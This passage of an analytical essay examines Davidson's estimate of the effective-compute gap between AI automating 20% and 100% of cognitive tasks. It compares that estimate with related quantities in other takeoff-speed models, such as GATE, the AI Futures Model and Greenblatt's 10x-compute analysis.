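| Every lower limit in Davidson's table | More than 5 OOMs, from horizon length | More than 10 |
| The same, without horizon length | More than 4 OOMs, from one kind of task | More than 7 |
| The same, without either | More than 3 OOMs, from differences between tasks | More than 5 |
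| Davidson's best guesses, treated as lower bounds | At least 5 OOMs | At least 10 |

The lower limit of 5 OOMs comes from horizon length, which Davidson trusts less than most of his other evidence. The lower limit of 4 comes from improvement within one kind of task, which the reviewer wanted to remove. Without these two, the highest lower limit is 3 OOMs, which is compatible with Davidson's best guess of 4. So the objection shows that 4 is too low only if we also accept horizon length or Davidson's upward adjustments.

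When the bounds are uncertain, taking the largest is likely to select one that is too high. Suppose the true value is 4 OOMs and three independent estimates of it each typically miss by 1 OOM in either direction. The largest will average about 4.8 OOMs. The lake example avoids this problem only because it assumes that both surveys are reliable.

The reviewer is nevertheless right about the brain evidence. If a comparison of brains shows only that the gap is at least 1 OOM, it gives no reason to lower an estimate of 5. Davidson could reply that the brain figures in his table are best guesses rather than lower bounds, since he has already raised them to allow for AI's uneven abilities. But he had to guess the size of that allowance, whereas the language tests give some data on it. The brain figures should therefore get less weight, and removing them gives 5 OOMs.

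The reviewer concluded that Davidson may be underestimating the gap, and that takeoff could be slower than his model predicts if a model of this kind is right. Overall, though, the reviewer thought there was a good chance of a much faster takeoff, because a new algorithmic trick might produce AGI within the decade in a way the model can't represent. A larger gap leads to a slower takeoff only if AI keeps advancing through steady growth in effective compute.

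### The ceiling on the gap

The consideration with the highest weight, the compute needed to train AGI, doesn't enter the average. It limits the gap from above. If today's best AI can't yet do 20% of cognitive tasks, the gap has to start somewhere above today's effective compute. It must therefore be smaller than the distance from today's systems to AGI:

ceiling = log₁₀(compute needed for AGI) − log₁₀(compute of today's largest run)

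The largest run when Davidson was writing had used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. With his median of 10^36 FLOP for AGI, the ceiling is 11.5 OOMs, which the full report rounds to 12. Davidson's summary uses the same two inputs but gives a ceiling of 7.5 OOMs. This must be a slip, because he then says that the limitations of current AI "tighten" the bound to 9, which is higher than 7.5. A ceiling of 7.5 would follow if AGI needed 10^32 FLOP.

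The figure of 9 comes from Davidson's judgement that even a run 300 times larger, at about 10^27 FLOP, would not produce AI that can do 20% of tasks. In the full report, he thinks the starting point is probably above 10^28, which would lower the ceiling to 8 OOMs, also the top of his range.

A ceiling of 8 or 9 OOMs hardly affects a best guess of 4, but the ceiling matters more if AGI is easier to train. Davidson therefore adjusts the gap to the AGI requirement:

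| Compute needed for AGI | Ceiling if the gap starts above 3 × 10^24 | Ceiling if it starts above 10^27 | Gap Davidson uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^30 FLOP | 5.5 OOMs | 3 OOMs | 2 to 3 OOMs |
| 10^33 FLOP | 8.5 OOMs | 6 OOMs | 3 OOMs |
| 10^36 FLOP | 11.5 OOMs | 9 OOMs | 4 OOMs |
| 10^38 FLOP | 13.5 OOMs | 11 OOMs | 5 to 6 OOMs |

The ceiling almost determines the estimated gap if AGI needs 10^30 FLOP, but has no effect if it needs 10^38. The gap is still larger at 10^38. Davidson thinks that if AGI needs that much compute, it is probably because some tasks require very long training episodes, while AI trained on short ones can still do a lot of valuable work. Horizon length and the differences between tasks therefore both matter more.

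The Monte Carlo analysis applies a ceiling automatically by rejecting draws that imply AI could already do more than 1% of the economy's tasks or more than 5% of the tasks in AI and chip research. If it kept every draw, the median gap would be 4 orders of magnitude, because for almost every input, half of the draws fall between the conservative value and the best guess, and half between the best guess and the aggressive value.

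Suppose a draw puts AGI at 10^30 FLOP and the gap at 4 OOMs. The model's curve extends half as far below the 20% mark as above it, so AI could do its first tasks at 10^24 FLOP. A run of 3 × 10^24 FLOP would be enough for about 4% of tasks, so the draw would fail the 1% test and the analysis would reject it. With AGI at 10^30 FLOP, only gaps smaller than about 3.75 OOMs pass. Tests like this rule out enough large gaps to lower the median to 3.3 OOMs.

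After a rejection, Davidson redraws every input except the AGI requirement. Davidson keeps that requirement because it comes from *Bio Anchors*, a forecast that had already been adjusted for the fact that AGI did not seem close. So whenever a low AGI requirement conflicts with a large gap, the gap must shrink.

In his strongest case for a slow takeoff, Davidson suggests reasoning in the other direction, from the size of the gap to a minimum for the AGI requirement. If we were confident that the gap was at least 5 OOMs and started above 10^27 FLOP, we would conclude that AGI requires more than 10^32 FLOP. We would then reject the low AGI requirement and keep the large gap.

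We should revise whichever of the two estimates we know less well, but both are uncertain. Davidson's 10^36 FLOP is the *Bio Anchors* median for AI that would transform the economy, plus one order of magnitude because he thinks AGI is harder. He describes the gap as second only to the AGI requirement "in terms of being very important but very uncertain". So the consideration with the highest weight in his table depends on the input he considers most uncertain. The argument for a ceiling is sound, but we can't be sure where the ceiling is.

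The ceiling on the gap has come down since 2023. By the figures in the 2025 update of Davidson's model, effective compute is now a little over 10^29 FLOP. If AGI needs 10^36 FLOP, the ceiling is about 7 OOMs, provided AI still can't do 20% of all cognitive work. If AGI needs only 2 × 10^32 FLOP, the estimate in the update, the ceiling is about 3 OOMs and a gap of 4 is impossible. The ceiling will keep falling until AI reaches the 20% mark, when it will equal the gap.

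### How much takeoff depends on the gap

The ends of Davidson's range, 1 and 8 OOMs, differ by a factor of ten million in compute. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* instead gives the range as 1 to 9 OOMs, and describes the estimate as the product of "a lot of hand-wavy considerations".

This uncertainty matters because takeoff speed depends heavily on the gap. When Davidson moved each input in turn from its conservative to its aggressive value, only the AGI requirement affected takeoff speed more than the gap did. The penalty for having many researchers work at once ranked third, and the returns to software research ranked fourth. The reviewer thought the gap was probably the most important input.

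In the toy model, a gap of 1 OOM takes about a year and a half to cross, and each further OOM adds two and a half years. The full model shortens takeoff for Davidson's best guess from 8 years to 5. If it shortened every other case in the same proportion, takeoff would last about 3 years with the brain evidence alone and about 6 without it.

The full model's results vary even more when several inputs change together. In Davidson's medium scenario, takeoff lasts 5 years with best-guess inputs, about 5 months with aggressive ones and 27 years with conservative ones. The effective-compute gap accounts for only part of this spread, because investment and the returns to research also change.

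Epoch AI calls the test of individual inputs a "superficial sensitivity analysis". The reviewer explained that this test can miss inputs that matter little when the others have their default values but a great deal when they don't. The reviewer wanted Davidson to average each input's effect over the possible values of the others, and to test inputs in pairs.

Davidson's fastest takeoffs, which last less than a year, mostly combine a small gap with plenty of room to use a larger share of the world's chips for one training run. Suppose the gap is 2 OOMs and the largest run uses a thousandth of the world's computing capacity. One company could buy most of a chip maker's output for a year, make its next run 100 times larger and cross the gap at once. If the largest run were already at the practical limit of a tenth of the world's capacity, crossing the same gap would take about five years at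 0.4 OOMs a year.

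## The same assumption in other models of AI progress

Davidson's factor of 10,000 would be more credible if other modellers had found a similar one from different evidence. Several models include a gap that serves the same purpose, but in some it comes from Davidson, and in others it is a different quantity, such as the gap between an average expert and the best one.

### Davidson's model with a gap of 100

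When Davidson's report came out in 2023, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo ran the model with different inputs. Two years earlier, he had written a story about the next five years of AI with an AGI requirement of about 3 × 10^29 FLOP in mind. He entered that figure in place of 10^36, reduced the gap from 10,000 to 100, and doubled the returns to software research, a change he thought fitted the data better. With these inputs, the model projected that AI would do 4% of AI research tasks in 2024 and 32% in 2026, with explosive growth from mid-2028.

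Kokotajlo chose a smaller gap because, as Davidson had argued, the gap is probably smaller if AGI needs less compute. A lower AGI requirement lowers the ceiling on the gap. With AGI at 3 × 10^29 FLOP and a gap of 4 OOMs, Davidson's curve implies that AI from the largest training run of the time could already do nearly 9% of all cognitive tasks, which was plainly false. With a gap of 2 OOMs, the curve implies that it could do none. The factor of 100 therefore follows from a low AGI requirement and adds no evidence about how much harder some tasks are than others.

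The forecast for 2026 looks accurate against the evidence from AI companies, which suggests that AI can do between 16 and 47% of AI research, but this seems to be because two errors offset each other. Effective compute grew much faster than Davidson's model assumed and is now a little over 10^29 FLOP. If the same curve applies to AI research, Kokotajlo's inputs imply that AI at that level could do more than 80% of it, well above what the evidence suggests.

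### The brain as an upper limit

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), the economists Korinek and Suh divide human work into tiny tasks and rank them by the computation a machine needs to perform each one. Adding two numbers is near the bottom, and walking on two legs over uneven ground is much higher. An "automation index" marks the hardest task that machines can do. It grows exponentially, so machines take over more of the tasks over time.

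What happens in the end depends on whether the ranking has a top. If some tasks need more computation than any limit one might name, machines never finish. If there is a hardest task, the index reaches it on a definite date. Korinek and Suh simulate four cases:

| Scenario | Hardest task? | Full automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | No | Never | Rise steadily |
| Baseline AGI | Yes | After 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse |
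| Aggressive AGI | Yes | After 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Burst of automation | No | Never | Collapse, then recover from about year 9 |

Even with an endless ranking, wages stop growing in the long run under the paper's economic assumptions if machines take over more than 18% of the remaining human tasks each year, because investment can't keep up. In the business-as-usual case, machines take over 1% a year.

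The argument for a hardest task is that the human brain has finite computing power. People can't do a task that needs more computation than a brain can supply, so a machine that had as much computing power as a brain, and used it at least as well, could do everything people do. This argument has the same effect as assuming that the human range is narrow. The village idiot and Einstein have brains of roughly equal capacity, so a limit based on capacity is almost the same for both, and a machine that reaches it has no higher human level left to reach.

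But a finite limit can be a long way off. The brain's capacity also bounds the computation needed to perform a task, whereas Davidson's gap concerns the computation needed to train a system that can perform it. On estimates from *Bio Anchors*, a person's brain does about 10^24 FLOP in its first 30 years, 12 OOMs less than Davidson's median for training AGI. People who agree about the brain's capacity could therefore disagree widely about how much computation training requires.

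The amount of computation the brain uses for a task may not even limit how much a machine needs. Korinek and Suh point out that a computer adds two numbers with a single FLOP, while a brain probably uses the equivalent of billions. But on tasks that evolution prepared us for, a machine with worse methods than the brain's can need more computation than the brain does.

Nor does the brain determine how far away the limit is in the simulations. Korinek and Suh chose the 20 and 5 years to match a forecast that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton made in May 2023, and placed the hardest task wherever the index would be on that date:

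distance to full automation = growth of the index per year × years until full automation

Korinek and Suh cite an estimate that the compute in leading AI systems doubles about every six months, or 0.6 OOMs a year. At that rate, the hardest task is 3 OOMs away in the aggressive scenario and 12 in the baseline. Since these distances are calculated from the scenarios' dates, the model can't provide evidence for a fast or slow takeoff. They use it to explore how each would affect wages, and taking the dates as given is reasonable for that purpose.

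These distances also start from a different point than Davidson's. The simulations begin with 61% of tasks automated. This share was chosen to match the fraction of income that goes to workers, so it includes everything older machines already do.

### A straight line from computing power to automation

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is a larger economic model in which spending on AI increases effective compute, AI automates more work, and the extra output pays for more AI. Its automation curve has three inputs. The first two are the share of tasks already automated (10%) and the effective compute needed to automate all tasks (10^36.5 FLOP). The third is Davidson's gap, adopted by name, which runs from the point where the automated share starts to rise to the point where it reaches 100%.

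Between those two points, the share rises in a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

share automated = 10% + 90% × (OOMs crossed ÷ gap)

Each OOM therefore automates the same share of tasks, whereas on Davidson's curve the later OOMs automate more.

Users enter the gap as a fraction of the 10.8 OOMs between the largest training run at the start of 2025, about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and full automation. The default fraction is 0.55 in the paper's table of inputs and 0.52 in the accompanying text, so the gap is 5.9 or 5.6 OOMs. The recommended range of 0.4 to 0.8 gives a gap of 4.3 to 8.6 OOMs.

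To compare this with Davidson's 4 OOMs, we have to allow for the 10% of tasks that machines had already taken over, because Davidson's 20% refers to work that people still did in 2020. Automating the last four fifths of the remaining human work takes four fifths of *GATE*'s line, or about 4.8 OOMs.

The paper reports "only weak evidence" for the fraction. It bases the default on the compute gap that would remain after a decade of growth. Several sources, including Davidson's report, suggest that AI could automate a substantial amount of work within a decade. At the trend the paper uses, a decade adds 5 OOMs of compute, which takes the largest run to about 10^30.5 FLOP. Full automation needs 10^36.5 FLOP, so 6 OOMs remain.

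This result depends heavily on the growth rate. The gap is in effective compute, which includes progress in algorithms, but the 5 OOMs leave out most of that progress. At Epoch's figure of 12-fold growth a year, a decade adds 10.8 OOMs, which is the entire distance to full automation, so the same subtraction would give a gap of zero. That answer is implausible, but it shows that the method measures only the difference between two forecasts, not a property of the tasks.

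The low and high ends of the range are similar guesses. At the low end, the paper supposes that 2 OOMs could take AI from an insignificant role to automating half the economy, so 4 OOMs would automate all of it. At the high end, automation starts to rise only 2 OOMs above the training runs of early 2025, which leaves about 9 OOMs for the rise to full automation.

A larger gap makes automation more gradual in *GATE*, as it does in Davidson's model. If effective compute grew 12-fold a year, developers would cross a gap of 5.9 OOMs in about five and a half years. But according to *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), *GATE* predicts a less aggressive takeoff than Davidson's model mainly because better AI there speeds up software research only by raising the money available for it, while AI in Davidson's model does the research directly.

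### Measuring superintelligence in experts

Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland wrote *Takeoff Forecast* for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. *Takeoff Forecast* estimates how long AI will take to get from the level of the best human AI researcher to a "superintelligent AI researcher", and doesn't use a gap between automating 20% and 100% of tasks. It measures the distance between those two levels by the differences between human researchers. A superintelligent AI researcher is above the best researcher at a leading AI company by twice the distance between that researcher and the company's median one.

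The distance is the number of doublings in the value of a researcher's work. If the best researcher is worth four times the median one (two doublings), the superintelligent researcher is worth 16 times the best (four doublings).

To turn this into time, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate how long human researchers would need to improve AI from the median level to the best, without AI's help or more computing power. Their median estimate is 5 years. They also assume that reaching the median level will have taken about 10 years' worth of research, so the extra 5 years multiply the total by 1.5. If equal multiples of research produce equal gains, as they assume, two more gains of that size require multiplying the total by 1.5 twice, from 15 years to about 34, which takes another 19 years.

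In general, if the human range takes *h* years to cross, the next step takes

(10 + *h*) × [((10 + *h*) ÷ 10)² − 1] years

| Years from median to best researcher | Years from best to superintelligent researcher |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 |
| 5 | 19 |
| 10 | 60 |
| 25 | 394 |

The human range therefore strongly affects the forecast. Kokotajlo and Lifland's 80% interval for the first column runs from 1 to 25 years, which is why their interval for the second runs from 2.3 to 380. These are years of unaided human work. They expect AI at the level of the best researcher to make software research 25 times as fast, and the superintelligent researcher to make it 250 times as fast. With these speedups, the median for this step falls from 19 years to about four months.

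Kokotajlo and Lifland use the human range in a new way, estimating how quickly AI will move beyond it from the effort needed to cross its upper part. They also separate effort from output, which Yudkowsky's chart did not do. In their forecast the range is narrow in effort, at about 0.6 doublings of research, but wide in output, because they assume that a company of the best researchers would progress around five times as fast as a company of median ones.

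The evidence for the output figure is a survey of eight current or former researchers and engineers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, most or all of them friends of the forecasters. The respondents' median answer was 6.25 times. The figure of 5 years of effort comes mainly from the forecasters' judgement of what new training methods AI would need. In December 2025, the forecasters added a disclaimer that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment".

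### How AI crosses the expert range

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaces that forecast. It keeps the unit but measures it in standard deviations, so that a superintelligent researcher is twice as many standard deviations above the best researcher as the best researcher is above the median. It no longer uses the brain to estimate how much compute AGI needs. The forecasters now extrapolate METR's time horizons to a level at which AI could do all of a company's coding, because they consider benchmark trends better evidence than comparisons with brains.

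After that point, takeoff depends mostly on "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments and learn from them. In the model's median case, each doubling of effective compute makes AI's taste about 1.19 times as valuable. A top researcher's taste is worth 3.7 times a median researcher's. AI therefore needs 7.6 doublings (2.3 OOMs) of effective compute to go from median to top.

That distance largely determines whether AI research speeds itself up. Each doubling in the pace of research takes less time than the last only if AI's taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find. In the median case, taste alone isn't quite enough, and each doubling takes 20% longer than the one before. With the other inputs fixed, doublings start getting shorter when the distance from median to top falls below 1.8 OOMs. At half the median distance, each doubling would take 22% less time than the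 last.

So a difference of half an OOM in the range of ability within one profession determines whether takeoff accelerates on its own or needs more computing power to keep going. The forecasters' uncertainty covers both, and doublings get faster in 38% of their simulations. With Lifland's inputs, the model gives a 26% chance that AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence within a year and a 43% chance that it does so within three. Lifland's own estimates, which allow for factors outside the model, are 30% and 60%.

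The AI Futures Project estimated how fast AI gains research taste from historical data on how quickly AI has moved through the human range on other measures. This is the same kind of evidence as the crossing times in chess and image recognition, and it has the same weakness. Crossing times differ greatly between tasks, and nobody knows which task research taste most resembles.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) is a simplified version of this model. In most of its simulations, research output rises by a factor of 300 to 3,000 by 2035. If that is right, the difficulty of the last 1% of research tasks may matter less for takeoff than Davidson's definition suggests, even though it could add several orders of magnitude to a gap like his.

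### What ten times the compute buys

Ryan Greenblatt worked in the other direction, from effective compute to ability, in Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* (2025). To work out how far above humans AI would be after a year of automated research, Greenblatt needed to know how much each OOM improves it. Greenblatt estimated that each OOM allows three times as many copies of the AI, makes each copy 1.25 times as fast, and raises its ability by about 1.2 standard deviations within a profession.

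In a profession of two million people, the best person is about 5 standard deviations above the median. At 1.2 standard deviations per OOM, this gives a human range of 4.2 OOMs. Greenblatt also offers a version based on rank, in which each OOM improves the AI's rank by a factor of 20, for example from 2,000th to 100th. Going from millionth to first then takes 4.6 OOMs. Both figures would be smaller if developers used the whole gain to increase ability instead of using some of it for extra copies or speed.

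The estimate of 1.2 is a compromise between sources that disagree. The last column converts each into the width of a profession.

| Evidence | Standard deviations per OOM | Median to best of two million |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on exams | About 1 | 5 OOMs |
| OpenAI's reasoning models in programming and mathematics contests | About 1 | 5 OOMs |
| AlphaGo Zero | 2 to 4 | 1.3 to 2.5 OOMs |
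| Brain size and IQ | 2 to 6 | 0.8 to 2.5 OOMs |

Davidson's evidence splits the same way, partly because much of it is the same evidence. Brains and Go suggest a short distance, and language models suggest a longer one. Greenblatt's brain calculation also starts from the link between brain volume and IQ, extends it to a tenfold difference in size, and depends on the same choice about whether larger brains should get more data. Greenblatt gives this calculation less weight than the record of language models, which seems right.

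The exam comparison is new, and it has an advantage over Davidson's impression of GPT-2 and GPT-3 because examiners had already measured how much people's scores vary. GPT-4 beat its predecessor by 0.5 standard deviations on the SAT and 1.9 on a calculus exam. But exams favor a model that has read an enormous amount of text. Greenblatt also suspects that AI moves through the top of the human range more slowly than 1.2 standard deviations per OOM.

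If the human range is narrower, the same amount of progress during takeoff takes AI further beyond us. Greenblatt's median estimate is 6 OOMs of progress in the first year after AI takes over AI research. At 1.2 standard deviations per OOM, that would put AI about 6 standard deviations above the best humans.

### Comparing the distances

The table converts every distance into OOMs. The conversion for *Takeoff Forecast* assumes that algorithms keep improving 2.83-fold a year during the 5 years from median to best, although a fixed team without more computing power would probably slow down.

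| Model | Distance measured | OOMs | Main basis | Shared evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks | 4 (1 to 8) | Brains, AI tests, judgement | Extends *Bio Anchors* |
| Kokotajlo's inputs | The same | 2 | A lower AGI requirement | Davidson's model and reasoning |
| *GATE* | First newly automated task to all tasks | 5.9 (4.3 to 8.6) | Forecasts of when automation begins | *Bio Anchors* and Davidson |
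| Korinek and Suh | 61% to 100% of tasks | 3 or 12 | Hinton's dates | None with Davidson, but no data on tasks |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland | Median to best AI researcher | 2.3 | Judgement | Same forecasters as the *AI Futures Model* |
| AI Futures Project | The same, for research taste | 2.3 | AI's past progress through the human range | Same forecasters as *Takeoff Forecast* |
| Redwood Research | Median to best of two million professionals | 4.2 | Exams, contests, Go, brains | Go and brains with Davidson |

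The first three rows concern nearly the same quantity, and their average is 4 OOMs. That average does not confirm Davidson's figure, because Kokotajlo took the smaller gap from Davidson's reasoning, and *GATE* combines an AGI requirement from *Bio Anchors* with forecasts that include Davidson's. The 2025 update that predicted AI's share of research for the end of 2026 also kept Davidson's distances in its central case.

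The last three rows agree better than they appear to. Greenblatt puts the median employee of an AI company 3 standard deviations below its few best researchers. At 1.2 standard deviations per OOM, that gap is 2.5 OOMs, close to the AI Futures Project's 2.3. However, the two estimates draw on similar records of AI catching up with people, and Lifland commented on Greenblatt's draft. They also concern differences between people in one profession, whereas Davidson's gap depends on differences between tasks.

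Kokotajlo and Lifland question whether any of these distances can be measured in effective compute. Researchers usually measure a better algorithm by how much less compute it needs to match an older system. But a new algorithm may also do things that the old one could not do with any amount of compute, just as the chess champion Magnus Carlsen could study for billions of years without matching the best chess programs. If no amount of compute would let the algorithms of 2020 do some paid work, Davidson's gap has no finite value in his units, even if developers with newer algorithms could cross it quickly.
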